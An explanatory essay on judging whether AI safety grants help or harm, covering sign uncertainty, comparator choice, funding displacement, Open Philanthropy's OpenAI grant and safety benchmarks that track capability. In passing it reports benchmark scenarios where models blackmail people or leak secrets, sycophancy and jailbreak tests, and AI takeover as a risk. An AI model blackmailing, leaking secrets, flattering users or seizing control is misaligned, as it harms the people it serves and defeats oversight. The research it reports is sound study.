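# Sign uncertainty and choice of comparator in evaluating AI safety spending

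## What a funder has to estimate, and why the sign matters

AI safety funding pays for research and policy work that aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, caused either by people losing control of an AI system or by someone misusing one. It comes from governments, foundations and private donors, some of whom also fund biosecurity (work against pandemics, including engineered ones) and work against nuclear war. To choose among such projects, a funder has to estimate how much each would lower the probability of disaster and what it would cost. For AI safety, the funder also has to estimate the direction of the effect, because some projects may raise the risk they aim to lower, for example by speeding up the development of more capable AI.

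The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones thinks the country could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. A funder has to judge how well each project would work, and some AI safety projects may increase the risk.

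### Catastrophic and existential risk

A funder first has to specify the outcome, because the terms in use cover very different events. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to harm human civilisation, or set it back, at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Philosophers tend to use "existential" more widely. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if it killed nobody. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction is a catastrophe only if it happens early, since humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe.

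Lawmakers sometimes use a much lower threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, which is about eight orders of magnitude more than 50. A project could make incidents that meet California's definition much rarer while barely changing the chance of extinction, so two evaluators who both write "catastrophic risk" may have estimated quite different things.

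### Basis points per dollar

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides what a project costs by what it achieves, or the reverse, with both measured against an alternative called the comparator. The CDC's explainer *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives an example in which screening 10,000 high-risk women for chlamydia costs $23,844 in tests and treatment, saves $13,033 in later treatment for pelvic inflammatory disease, and prevents 10.6 cases of that disease. The net cost is $10,811, or about $1,020 per case prevented. The comparator here is no screening, and comparing with another screening programme would give a different figure.

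Someone who funds work to prevent catastrophes has no cases to count. Funders usually measure a project's effect in basis points (bp), each one hundredth of a percentage point of the probability of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% has removed one. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) is a question about what a basis point is worth, posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited money). One respondent calculated that, with eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 deaths on average. The questioner was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point where the estimate was solid, and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. A note added in 2022 describes these prices as off-the-cuff and includes a guess that the right ones are higher, so they indicate only the rough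 scale.

Nobody knows in advance what a project will do, so the funder uses an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 10% chance of removing 10 bp and a 90% chance of having no effect has an expected value of 1 bp, even though neither outcome is 1 bp.

The probabilities are judgements. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that randomised trials are impossible because nobody can try different strategies on several copies of the world. The CDC's analysts could use data on how often screening catches an infection, but a funder of AI safety research may never learn whether a grant helped.

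### Uncertainty about size and uncertainty about sign

NunoSempere's own estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of existential risk removed, so the top of the range is almost 700 times the bottom. To get these figures, NunoSempere guessed how much risk the AI safety community has removed so far (between 1 and 200 basis points) and compared that with the number of people in the community, their cost per year and the length of their careers. Technical safety research would be a bargain by any standard at the bottom of the range, but it would fail the forum questioner's test at the top.

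All of that is uncertainty about size. The 700-fold range does not include sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether a project's overall effect is good or bad. The estimate has no outcomes below zero because NunoSempere chose to model only the good that the community has done, on the ground that technical safety research is relatively harmless. NunoSempere concedes in the same essay that the community's overall value might be negative, for instance because it may have alerted less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could become.

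Doubt about the size of a project's effect has different consequences for a funder than doubt about its sign. Suppose the only question about a $100 million project is how much risk it removes. At worst, the money buys nothing. Better information might change the project's ranking, and a funder who misjudges it loses whatever the money would have done elsewhere, which may be a serious loss but has a limit. If the sign is in doubt, at worst the funder spends $100 million and makes the world more dangerous. If the expected value is below zero, keeping the money is better than funding the project. The project would be a bad idea even if it were free, and a bigger grant would probably do more damage.

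A real chance of harm lowers a project's expected value, often by a lot, but does not by itself make it negative. In a 2023 model published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy described twelve hypothetical $100 million projects using four inputs: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the amount of risk removed if it is, and the relative size of the harm if it isn't. Two of the projects differ only in the chance that an effect is good, which is 90% for one and 55% for the other. The first removes an expected 1.6 basis points of risk per $1 billion and the second 0.8, so the lower chance alone halves the expected value.

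None of Duffy's projects has a negative expected value, because Duffy set them up that way. The harm from a backfire (an outcome in which a project meant to reduce risk increases it) is never larger than the benefit from a success, and Duffy lists the assumption that every project has a positive expected value as one of the ways the model favours this kind of spending. A funder can therefore use the exercise to see how much a chance of harm lowers a project's expected value, but not to find out whether real projects have negative expected value.

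### How close to even the odds may be

Some people who work on AI safety, and want others to join them, think the odds of doing good are barely above even. The best-known statement of this view is in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025 and released that October. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone on a well-defined project could be 60% confident of doing good, or if it was more like 51/49. Karnofsky replied, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", and expected the figure to drift towards "50+ε%", just over 50%, as people noticed more considerations they had missed.

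Karnofsky's remark was about effects on the whole long-run future, over billions of years, and he said that malaria nets would also come out close to 50/50 on that basis. Wiblin suggested that over 20 to 50 years the odds for work such as alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) were nearer 60/40, though the most likely result by far was no effect. Karnofsky more or less agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for narrower aims, but doubted that such aims draw most people to the field. A funder who measures basis points of catastrophe risk over the coming decades is asking a narrower question than Karnofsky was, and can reasonably start from better odds.

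He also agreed that doubling all such work at once would have better odds than a single project, since noise shrinks as the sample grows. For example, if 2,500 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, together they have about an 84% chance of doing good on balance. But projects that rest on the same theory of what makes AI dangerous will tend to be wrong together, so adding more of them improves the odds much less.

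In support, Karnofsky offers a set of mechanisms but no data on how often they operate. One of them bears on the choice of outcome. Better techniques for controlling AI systems make the systems less likely to seize power, but could also help a small group of people seize it. A funder who counts only extinction would probably score such research as a gain. Another funder who agrees on every fact but uses Bostrom's wider definition, which also counts permanent tyranny, might score it as a loss.

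Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Karnofsky's remark and gives a similar figure, "maybe 60%", for the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but warns that his estimate could easily change. The two figures don't confirm each other, because Schmied's is about the whole field to date and Karnofsky's is about a single project's effects for all time. Neither concludes that people should stop working on AI safety. Karnofsky still considers AI probably the most valuable cause to work on, but by a smaller margin than many of his colleagues believe, and a main reason he gives is sign uncertainty.

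### Three hypothetical projects

A made-up example shows how the estimates combine. A funder is considering three projects. Project A is AI safety research whose authors publish everything openly. Project B is biosecurity work. Project C is the same research as A, but its authors restrict who can see the results. For all three, "catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, from any cause, over the same period.

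| Hypothetical project | Cost | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Risk removed if good | Risk added if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open AI safety research | $100 million | 50% | 70% | 4 bp | 2 bp |
| B: biosecurity work | $100 million | 50% | 95% | 2 bp | 1 bp |
| C: A's research, restricted release | $90 million | 50% | 90% | 3 bp | 1 bp |

Start with A, and suppose that it has some effect. There is a 70% chance that it removes 4 bp, which contributes 2.8, and a 30% chance that it adds 2 bp, which takes away 0.6. That leaves 2.2 bp. But A has an effect only half the time, so its expected value is half of 2.2, or 1.1 bp. The same steps for all three give:

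- A: 0.5 × (0.70 × 4 − 0.30 × 2) = 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 bp
- B: 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1) = 0.5 × 1.85 = 0.925 bp
- C: 0.5 × (0.90 × 3 − 0.10 × 1) = 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3 bp

Per $1 billion, that is 11 bp for A, 9.25 bp for B and about 14.4 bp for C. These numbers are generous, since the nine projects that Duffy did not class as implausible range from 0.2 to 7.2 bp per $1 billion. The example therefore shows how to do the arithmetic and is not evidence of what real grants achieve.

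A has a higher expected value than B even though it is six times as likely to do harm (15% against 2.5%, after allowing for the half of cases in which nothing happens). Whether a funder should accept that depends partly on their attitude to risk, which an expected value leaves out. Counting the harm also moves C ahead of A. A funder who ignored the bad outcomes would credit A with 1.4 bp, C with 1.35 and B with 0.95, and would conclude that open publication (A) removes the most risk.

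The same calculation can be done with Karnofsky's odds. If an effect of A were only 51% likely to be good, with everything else as in the table, A's expected value would fall from 1.1 to 0.53 bp. That is well below B's but still above zero, because A's good outcome is twice the size of its bad one. If the bad outcome were also 4 bp, the expected value would be only 0.04 bp. At 5 bp it would be about −0.2 bp, and the funder would do better to keep the $100 million. So when the odds are near even, a funder can't tell whether a project is worth funding without also estimating how large the harm would be. The break-even point, at which the expected benefit is zero, depends on both the odds and the size of the harm.

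A funder would first choose the comparator, then trace how each project could do harm and weigh any speed-up of AI development against the gain in safety. The funder would next build a model that allows for effects in either direction and check for dominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative achieves at least as much at no greater cost, and either achieves more or costs less. The funder would then decide how much extra weight to give the risk of doing harm, and what to do if the evidence doesn't settle whether a project's net effect is good or bad. Finally, the funder would rank the projects against biosecurity and nuclear-risk work.

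## Choosing what to compare a project with

Project A's 1.1 bp is the difference between a world where the team does the research and one where nobody does. Comparing A with something else changes the number and can make it negative, even though A itself hasn't changed. A funder might reasonably use any of five comparators, which suit different decisions.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Expected value of A |
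|---|---|---|
| No project | Does A lower the risk at all? | +1.1 bp |
| Current practice | Is A better than what the funder pays for now? | Depends on the current programme |
| Best other use of the money, here B | Should the $100 million go to A or to B? | 1.1 − 0.925 = +0.175 bp |
| A safer version of the project, here C | Should the funder insist on restricted release? | 1.1 − 1.3 = −0.2 bp |
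| What the staff and other funders would otherwise do | What does the grant itself change? | −0.2 bp if the team would have done C; between 0.44 and 0.995 bp in the funding cases below |

Money that funders don't give to A will normally go to some other project, so few of them have to choose between A and nothing. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives the economist's view that an investment is worth making only if it produces more value than the activity it displaces. If A displaces B, it passes that test by 0.175 bp, about a sixth of the headline figure. This margin is so small that if B's chance of having any effect were 60% instead of 50%, B would be worth 1.11 bp, slightly more than A.

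A lowers risk by 0.2 bp less than C, and what that means depends on what would happen without the grant. If neither project will go ahead unless this funder pays, and the funder can pay for either, then A still lowers risk by 1.1 bp, but the funder gives up a further 0.2 bp by not asking for restricted release. (C also costs $10 million less, which matters later in the check for dominated options.) If the team already has backing for C and will drop it to do A if it gets the grant, then the grant raises risk by 0.2 bp compared with the funder doing nothing, even though A lowers risk compared with doing neither project.

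The funder will rarely know for certain what the team would do without the grant. Let q be the probability that it would do C, and assume that if it didn't do C, it would do nothing relevant. The grant is then worth 1.1 − 1.3q bp, ignoring whatever C's backers do with the money they save. This is 0.45 bp at q = 50% and falls to zero at about q = 85%.

The same reasoning applies to people who advise donors. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, abrahamrowe (2025) points out that moving $1 million from a use worth 95 units of value per dollar to one worth 105 achieves as much as moving it from a useless project to one worth 10. abrahamrowe also discusses the objection that talented people have alternatives too, which may be better than the donor's, and considers it fairly strong. In AI safety, those alternatives vary a great deal.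 A researcher whose grant falls through might join an AI company's safety team or take a job making its models more capable.

### The rule in health economics

Governments use health economists' analyses to decide which treatments to pay for, so health economists have had to settle on a rule for choosing comparators. According to iDSI's *Comparators*, part of a guide to economic evaluation in health, the comparator should "accurately reflect the decision problem". The main analysis should compare the new treatment with therapies in routine use, and analysts should, at a minimum, add a comparison with doing nothing. Under Ghana's national guidance, *Standards for the conduct and reporting of health technology assessments*, routine care is also the preferred comparator, and analysts must justify a comparison with doing nothing. NICE, which advises the health service in England on whether treatments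 are worth buying, allows "no activity" as a comparator if current practice is to do nothing.

A hospital that already gives its patients one drug wants to know whether to switch to another. Comparing the new drug with no drug would address a choice the hospital doesn't face.

Routine care can be a weak comparator because it may itself be poor value. Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2020) show the effect with made-up treatments in *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA*. They suppose that a health service will pay up to $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health. One treatment costs $30,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs. It would replace a treatment that costs $12,000 and yields 0.7, so the extra 0.1 QALY costs $18,000, or $180,000 per QALY, and the new treatment fails. Another treatment costs $90,000 and also yields 0.8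 QALYs, but it would replace one that costs $88,000 and yields 0.7. Its extra 0.1 QALY costs $2,000, or $20,000 per QALY, so it passes. The health service would therefore reject the first treatment and accept the second, which costs three times as much for the same benefit.

When Sacristán and colleagues compare both treatments with one common reference, which costs $5,000 and yields 0.25 QALYs, the order reverses. The cheaper treatment comes to about $45,000 per QALY and the more expensive one to about $155,000. They recommend using a common reference, such as an efficient public health programme, as a cross-check on the usual comparison. The World Health Organization's "generalised" method goes further and compares every treatment, including those already in use, with doing nothing.

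A funder of catastrophe work can make the same mistake. Suppose the funder spends $95 million on a weak AI programme that removes 0.2 bp. Replacing it with A would remove another 0.9 bp for another $5 million, or 180 bp per $1 billion. Compared with funding no project, A removes 11 bp per $1 billion. Both figures are correct, but the first is high mainly because the old programme is bad, and it is no reason to prefer A to B.

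Sign uncertainty makes a poor comparator more dangerous than it usually is in medicine. Suppose the current programme adds 0.5 bp of risk and its proposed replacement adds 0.2 bp. A comparison with current practice shows a gain of 0.3 bp, and the replacement is the right choice if the funder must pay for one of the two. But a funder who can stop altogether should stop. Only a comparison with no project would show that stopping is better, which is a strong reason to follow iDSI and always include one. Habits common across the field can hide harm similarly. If most AI safety teams publish everything, the risk from open publication will largely cancel out when A is compared with a typical project, because both carry it.

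### When someone else would have paid

A grant can also displace other funders' money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares this to a wedding registry. If a great-aunt has already bought the toaster, the next guest will buy something else. The great-aunt's money gets the couple an extra present, but that present is whatever the next guest chose instead.

Suppose that other funders would have paid for A with 60% probability. The grant causes A to happen in only 40% of cases. In the rest, A would have gone ahead anyway, and the grant frees $100 million of other people's money. So the grant is worth

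0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × (the value of what the others do with the freed money).

If the funder expects others to leave the freed money idle, the second term is zero and the grant's estimated value is 0.44 bp. If the funder expects them to give it to B, the second term is 0.6 × 0.925, or 0.555, and the estimate rises to 0.995 bp, more than twice as much.

GiveWell's estimates show how much this can matter. For a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine, its researchers put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. In Sokoto they rate the programme at around 30 times the value of giving people cash, but in Togo only around 11 times, and they give the difference in those chances as one important reason. They also count the good that the freed money would do. At the time, they thought money freed at the Global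 Fund, one of the two funders, would do about 14% as much good as the malaria programme. If the money freed by A did 14% as much good as A, the grant would be worth about 0.53 bp, close to the idle case.

None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the money is used harmfully. If the other funders would put it into a project that adds more than about 0.73 bp of risk, the grant for A does harm on balance, however good A is.

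The comparison so far assumes that the funder would otherwise keep the money. If the funder would otherwise fund B, and nobody else would, then a grant to B is worth 0.925 bp. A is better by 0.07 bp if other funders would move their money to B when this funder chooses A, since both projects then usually get funded whichever one the funder picks. If the other funders' money would stay idle, A is worse by 0.485 bp, and the funder should pay for B and hope that someone else pays for A.

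Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has modelled the limiting case in which all donors want to maximise impact and share the same estimates. If one of them gives to a project that the others would certainly have funded, the effect is to fund the next project on their list. GiveWell (2021) describes this happening with its own donors. If it plans to fill a charity's $5 million funding gap first and someone gives that charity $50, then $50 of GiveWell's money moves to the second charity on its list.

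Grants can attract other funders' money as well as displace it, and an evaluator has to subtract what the attracted money would otherwise have achieved. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) works through an example in which a charity spends $5,000 on pills, the government spends another $5,000 handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell used to add up everyone's costs, which gives $10 per life saved. It now counts only the charity's $5,000 but subtracts the 250 lives from the benefit, which gives about $6.67. A grantmaker who claims credit for attracting other funders to A should likewise subtract the value of whatever those funders stopped paying for.

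A figure like 60% is hard to estimate. GiveWell calls its own estimates of this kind guesses, and says that they involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. It can usefully check them by looking back at programmes it declined to see how many found money elsewhere. An AI safety funder could do the same with rejected applicants at little cost, but for now the data are poor. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model for dividing money between AI, global health, animal welfare and other causes. It lists the effect of one funder on another as something the model can't capture well, and adds that displacement may be a smaller problem in small fields, where fewer funders could step in.

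### "No project" does not mean "no change"

Comparing a project with no project requires a forecast, although it sounds like the simplest of the five comparisons. The funder has to predict how the coming years would go without the project, including what AI companies, governments and other researchers would do.

Suppose a project would develop a method that makes AI systems easier to control. The baseline risk (the probability of catastrophe if the project does not happen) is 20 basis points (bp) a year for ten years, and the method would cut it by 5%, or 1 bp a year. If nobody else would ever find the method, the project removes about 10 bp of risk. If an AI company would have found it two years later, the project removes about 2 bp, because the world would have had the method from the third year anyway. In the second case, an evaluator who compares the project with the world as it was on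 the day of the grant overstates the benefit fivefold.

GiveWell has made a similar mistake with far slower-moving programmes. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), a follow-up to GiveWell's critical review of its own research, lists among its mistakes a failure to account for people who get the same treatment from other sources. Sacristán and colleagues add that standard care changes faster in some areas of medicine than in others, so comparisons with it don't mean the same thing everywhere. The pace of change probably differs even more between AI safety and nuclear security. A two-year-old comparator may still describe nuclear policy fairly well, but in AI safety it would describe systems that companies have since replaced.

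Harms need the same correction, but the corrections for benefits and harms need not be equal. A's 1.1 bp is 1.4 bp of expected benefit minus 0.3 bp of expected harm. If the funder has overlooked other teams who would make most of the same discoveries but not publish them openly, much of the benefit would have come anyway, while the harm from open publication would not. If those teams would have supplied 79% of the benefit and none of the harm, A would break even. If they would have published as freely as A's team, benefit and harm would shrink together and the sign would stay the same.

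Rethink Priorities' model lets users apply a multiplier to each fund to reflect how they expect AI to change its cost-effectiveness. A multiplier below 1 might mean that AI developments will undermine the fund's plan or produce the same results without it. This is better than ignoring AI's effect, but a single multiplier can't represent a case in which a project's benefits would have happened without it but its harms wouldn't. A funder who is unsure whether a project is net positive should adjust its benefits and harms separately.

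### One more grant and the whole field

People also ask whether AI safety work as a whole has done more good than harm. Answering that requires comparing this world with one in which the field never existed. That world would differ from ours in who runs the AI companies, what their researchers know and what laws apply to them, and nobody can describe it with much confidence. Someone deciding on one more grant can avoid this problem by taking the existing field as given and looking only at what the next $100 million would change.

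The Center for Global Development draws the same distinction for Gavi, an international fund for childhood vaccines. Analysts who help Gavi divide its budget can understandably ignore other kinds of health spending, but someone deciding whether to create Gavi has to compare it with those alternatives.

Even when everyone agrees on the benefits, a programme's average cost-effectiveness can be a poor guide to the next grant's. In GiveWell's example, a charity could save 200 lives for $1 million in the areas with the most malaria, and another 250 lives for $2 million in areas with less. The average is about $6,700 per life, but once the charity has raised the first $1 million, further donations save a life for every $8,000. NunoSempere's estimate of the cost per basis point is also an average, taken over the whole AI safety community, so it is at best a rough guide to the cost of the next basis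 point.

When it is uncertain whether spending helps or harms, the average effect of past spending and the effect of the next grant can have opposite signs. The field may have done a great deal of good, while the next grant would mainly speed up AI development. Or the field may have done irreversible harm by drawing attention to AI, while the next grant, for careful defensive work, is clearly worth making.

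### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old and later made ChatGPT. People who worry about AI risk still argue about the grant, and much of their argument is about what to compare it with.

Open Philanthropy published its case for the grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It expected the main benefits to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money itself. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, and that a close relationship would be worth more than any particular line of research.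 It also thought that general support would probably do good in its own right.

Critics point to OpenAI's part in speeding up AI. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 podcast interview, Patel raised the grant to OpenAI as a possible case of a donation doing harm. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI was probably much more concerned about AI risk than the company that would have existed in its place.

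That reply compares a world with OpenAI to one without it, so it supports the grant only if OpenAI's existence depended on the grant. It almost certainly didn't, as OpenAI had been running since 2015. The critics' charge has the same problem, because OpenAI may have made the world more dangerous even if the $30 million didn't contribute to that. Karnofsky made this distinction in the interview, saying that the grant was a different matter from OpenAI's overall record because much of its purpose was to gain a role in early decisions.

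Critics and defenders of the grant disagree about what OpenAI would have done with $30 million less. Critics tend to assume that it would have run fewer experiments or accepted worse terms from investors, and so moved more slowly. Defenders assume that earlier backers would have given more, or that OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner, and so made the same progress in about the same time. The grant bought a board seat on either assumption, but it also sped OpenAI up somewhat only if the critics' assumption is correct.

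The verdict on the grant can depend on how likely it is that the money was truly extra. Suppose, using invented figures, that the board seat reduced risk by 1 bp, and that $30 million of extra research would have increased it by 3 bp by speeding up AI. If there is a 20% chance that the money was extra, the grant reduced risk by 0.4 bp on average. If the chance is 50%, it increased risk by 0.5 bp. Two people who agree on everything OpenAI did and how dangerous it was could still disagree about whether the grant was a mistake, because they give different odds that the money was extra.

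The only relevant fact in the 2017 document is that OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" apart from Open Philanthropy. This makes the defenders' assumption more plausible, but a laboratory with other income may still do more with an extra $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy mentioned the revenue to explain why it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. It published no estimate of what OpenAI would have done without the money, so critics and defenders have had to make their own.

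The board seat also needs a comparator, either the person who would otherwise have held it or an empty seat. Outsiders know little about what the seat changed. Some critics care more about the grant's effect on staffing than about the money. They argue that the grant worked as an endorsement and led people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. Whether that did harm depends on what those people would have done instead and who would have filled their posts. The grant can also be compared with the best other use of the $30 million, which was much more than Open Philanthropy had recommended for any other group working on AI risk.

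After its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, which is the right comparison for evaluating the grant. When deciding whether to renew the grant, it also planned to ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk. A yes would have been weak evidence that the grant had helped, because OpenAI might have been just as positive a force without it.

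### Stating the comparator in a grant write-up

A usable rule is to write down, before estimating any effects, which decision the funder is making and what will happen if the funder declines. This scenario should cover the funder's own money, the team, other funders and the rest of the field, with probabilities where more than one outcome is likely. The write-up should then give two values for the project side by side, one compared with this scenario and one compared with no project.

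NICE works in this order, fixing the relevant comparators in a "scope" that sets the terms of the evaluation. The order matters because someone who picks the comparator last can pick a flattering one, and for A the choices range from −0.2 to 1.1 bp. It also helps if someone with no tie to the applicant supplies the probabilities. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which AI laboratories mattered most, and disclosed that two of those advisers were OpenAI researchers.

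For A, the statement might read: "If we say no, we will give the $100 million to B. There is a 60% chance that other funders will then pay for A. If we pay for A ourselves, we expect those funders to pay for B. Compared with saying no, the grant removes an expected 0.07 bp of risk. Compared with a world in which nobody does A, the project removes 1.1 bp." A reader who thinks the chance of other funding is only 20% can use that figure instead, which raises the grant's expected risk reduction to 0.14 bp.

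## How AI safety work can increase risk

Project A has a 15% chance of adding 2 bp of risk. To defend a figure like that, a funder has to explain how the harm would come about and what would show that it had begun. Schmied compiled his June 2026 list because he knew of no good one for AI safety as a whole. It has eight entries:

- governance work that backfires, for example by raising the risk of war between great powers
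- activism that turns people against the cause
- work that makes a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by humans more likely, when the human one might be worse
- attempts at control that make AI systems hostile
- harm to AI systems that matter morally
- weak or misleading work that creates a false sense of security
- a loss of integrity as the field grows and becomes more professional
- capabilities externalities, which are gains in general AI ability that result from work aimed at safety

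Schmied gives no probability or size for any of these. He gives only a probability of about 60% that the field has been net positive, and adds that he has no properly considered view. That figure can't show whether the field's expected value is positive, because expected value also depends on how large the gains and harms are.

### Research that makes AI more capable

Research meant to make an AI system safer can also make it better at ordinary tasks or easier to sell. Companies then adopt the method, earn more and build stronger systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare.

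In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) distinguish three ways a model can become more truthful: getting more facts right, better judging how likely it is to be right (calibration), and asserting only what it holds to be true (honesty). Getting more facts right is simply a capability gain, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration and honesty.

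Some researchers think greater capability has mixed effects, since a more intelligent system could avoid more accidents but could also do more damage in the wrong hands. They therefore propose reporting two measurements for each new method: the gain on a safety measure, such as how well a system spots anomalies (inputs unlike those it trained on), and the change on a test of general ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. A method that improves the safety measure without changing general ability clearly improves the balance between the two. Their data on image classifiers suggest that this is possible. More accurate classifiers tend to spot anomalies better, but some methods improve detection with little gain in accuracy.

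Some researchers argue that they must build more capable systems to study the dangers of such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many tractable safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can leave capability to the rest of the field, which already works on it extensively. They also doubt that a well-meaning team could race ahead and reliably keep a large lead.

A funder can easily ask for both numbers in every technical grant report. But they measure only a method's direct effect on the models its inventors tried. They leave out the effect of a method that makes a product much more pleasant to use without changing test scores, or of a paper that shows rival teams which ideas to pursue. If both numbers rise, the funder still has to convert the speed-up into added risk to judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

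Restricting who sees the results prevents some of this harm, which may explain why project C has a 5% chance of doing harm and project A has a 15% chance. The remaining 5% would come from causes that secrecy doesn't address, such as false reassurance.

### How far safety benchmarks track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal works only if the safety metric measures something other than general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for commonly used safety benchmarks (standard scored tests). They standardised 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its "capabilities score". They then ranked the models by this score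 and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capabilities is near that level is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

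| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (a test for research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
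| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They suggest it happens because people tend to count anything a safety team publishes as safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

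A high correlation does not show that work on a benchmark speeds up AI. It suggests that scores would have risen anyway as models grew, so what it mainly reduces is a project's benefit compared with no project. The negative correlations are a reason to worry about speed-ups, because on those measures the more capable models were less safe. (For WMDP this is almost true by design, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology.)

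Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar check in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They tested the models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. On a scale from −1 to 1, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks and −0.44 with good behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards) was only 0.08. When they added more models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation with good behaviour weakened to −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34, though chance could explain both changes.

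Correlations based on only a few models can be badly misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to have found that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A funder who reads that a benchmark "doesn't correlate with capability" should first check how many models the researchers tested.

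*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 such benchmarks. Several had produced preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The paper classes 24 of the 40 as covering safety only, so most of them can't by themselves supply the paired figures that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted.

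Models of very different ability are also difficult to compare. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon. To judge a project, a funder should therefore ask for results from the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often neglected such norms once a benchmark became popular.

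### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about a capabilities externality concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

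In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work, arguing that researchers needed a working version of the simple approach before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. He doubted that it had sped up AI much, because RLHF wasn't yet important to companies' revenue, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and others would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought that holding the method back would have gained less time than it seemed to, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

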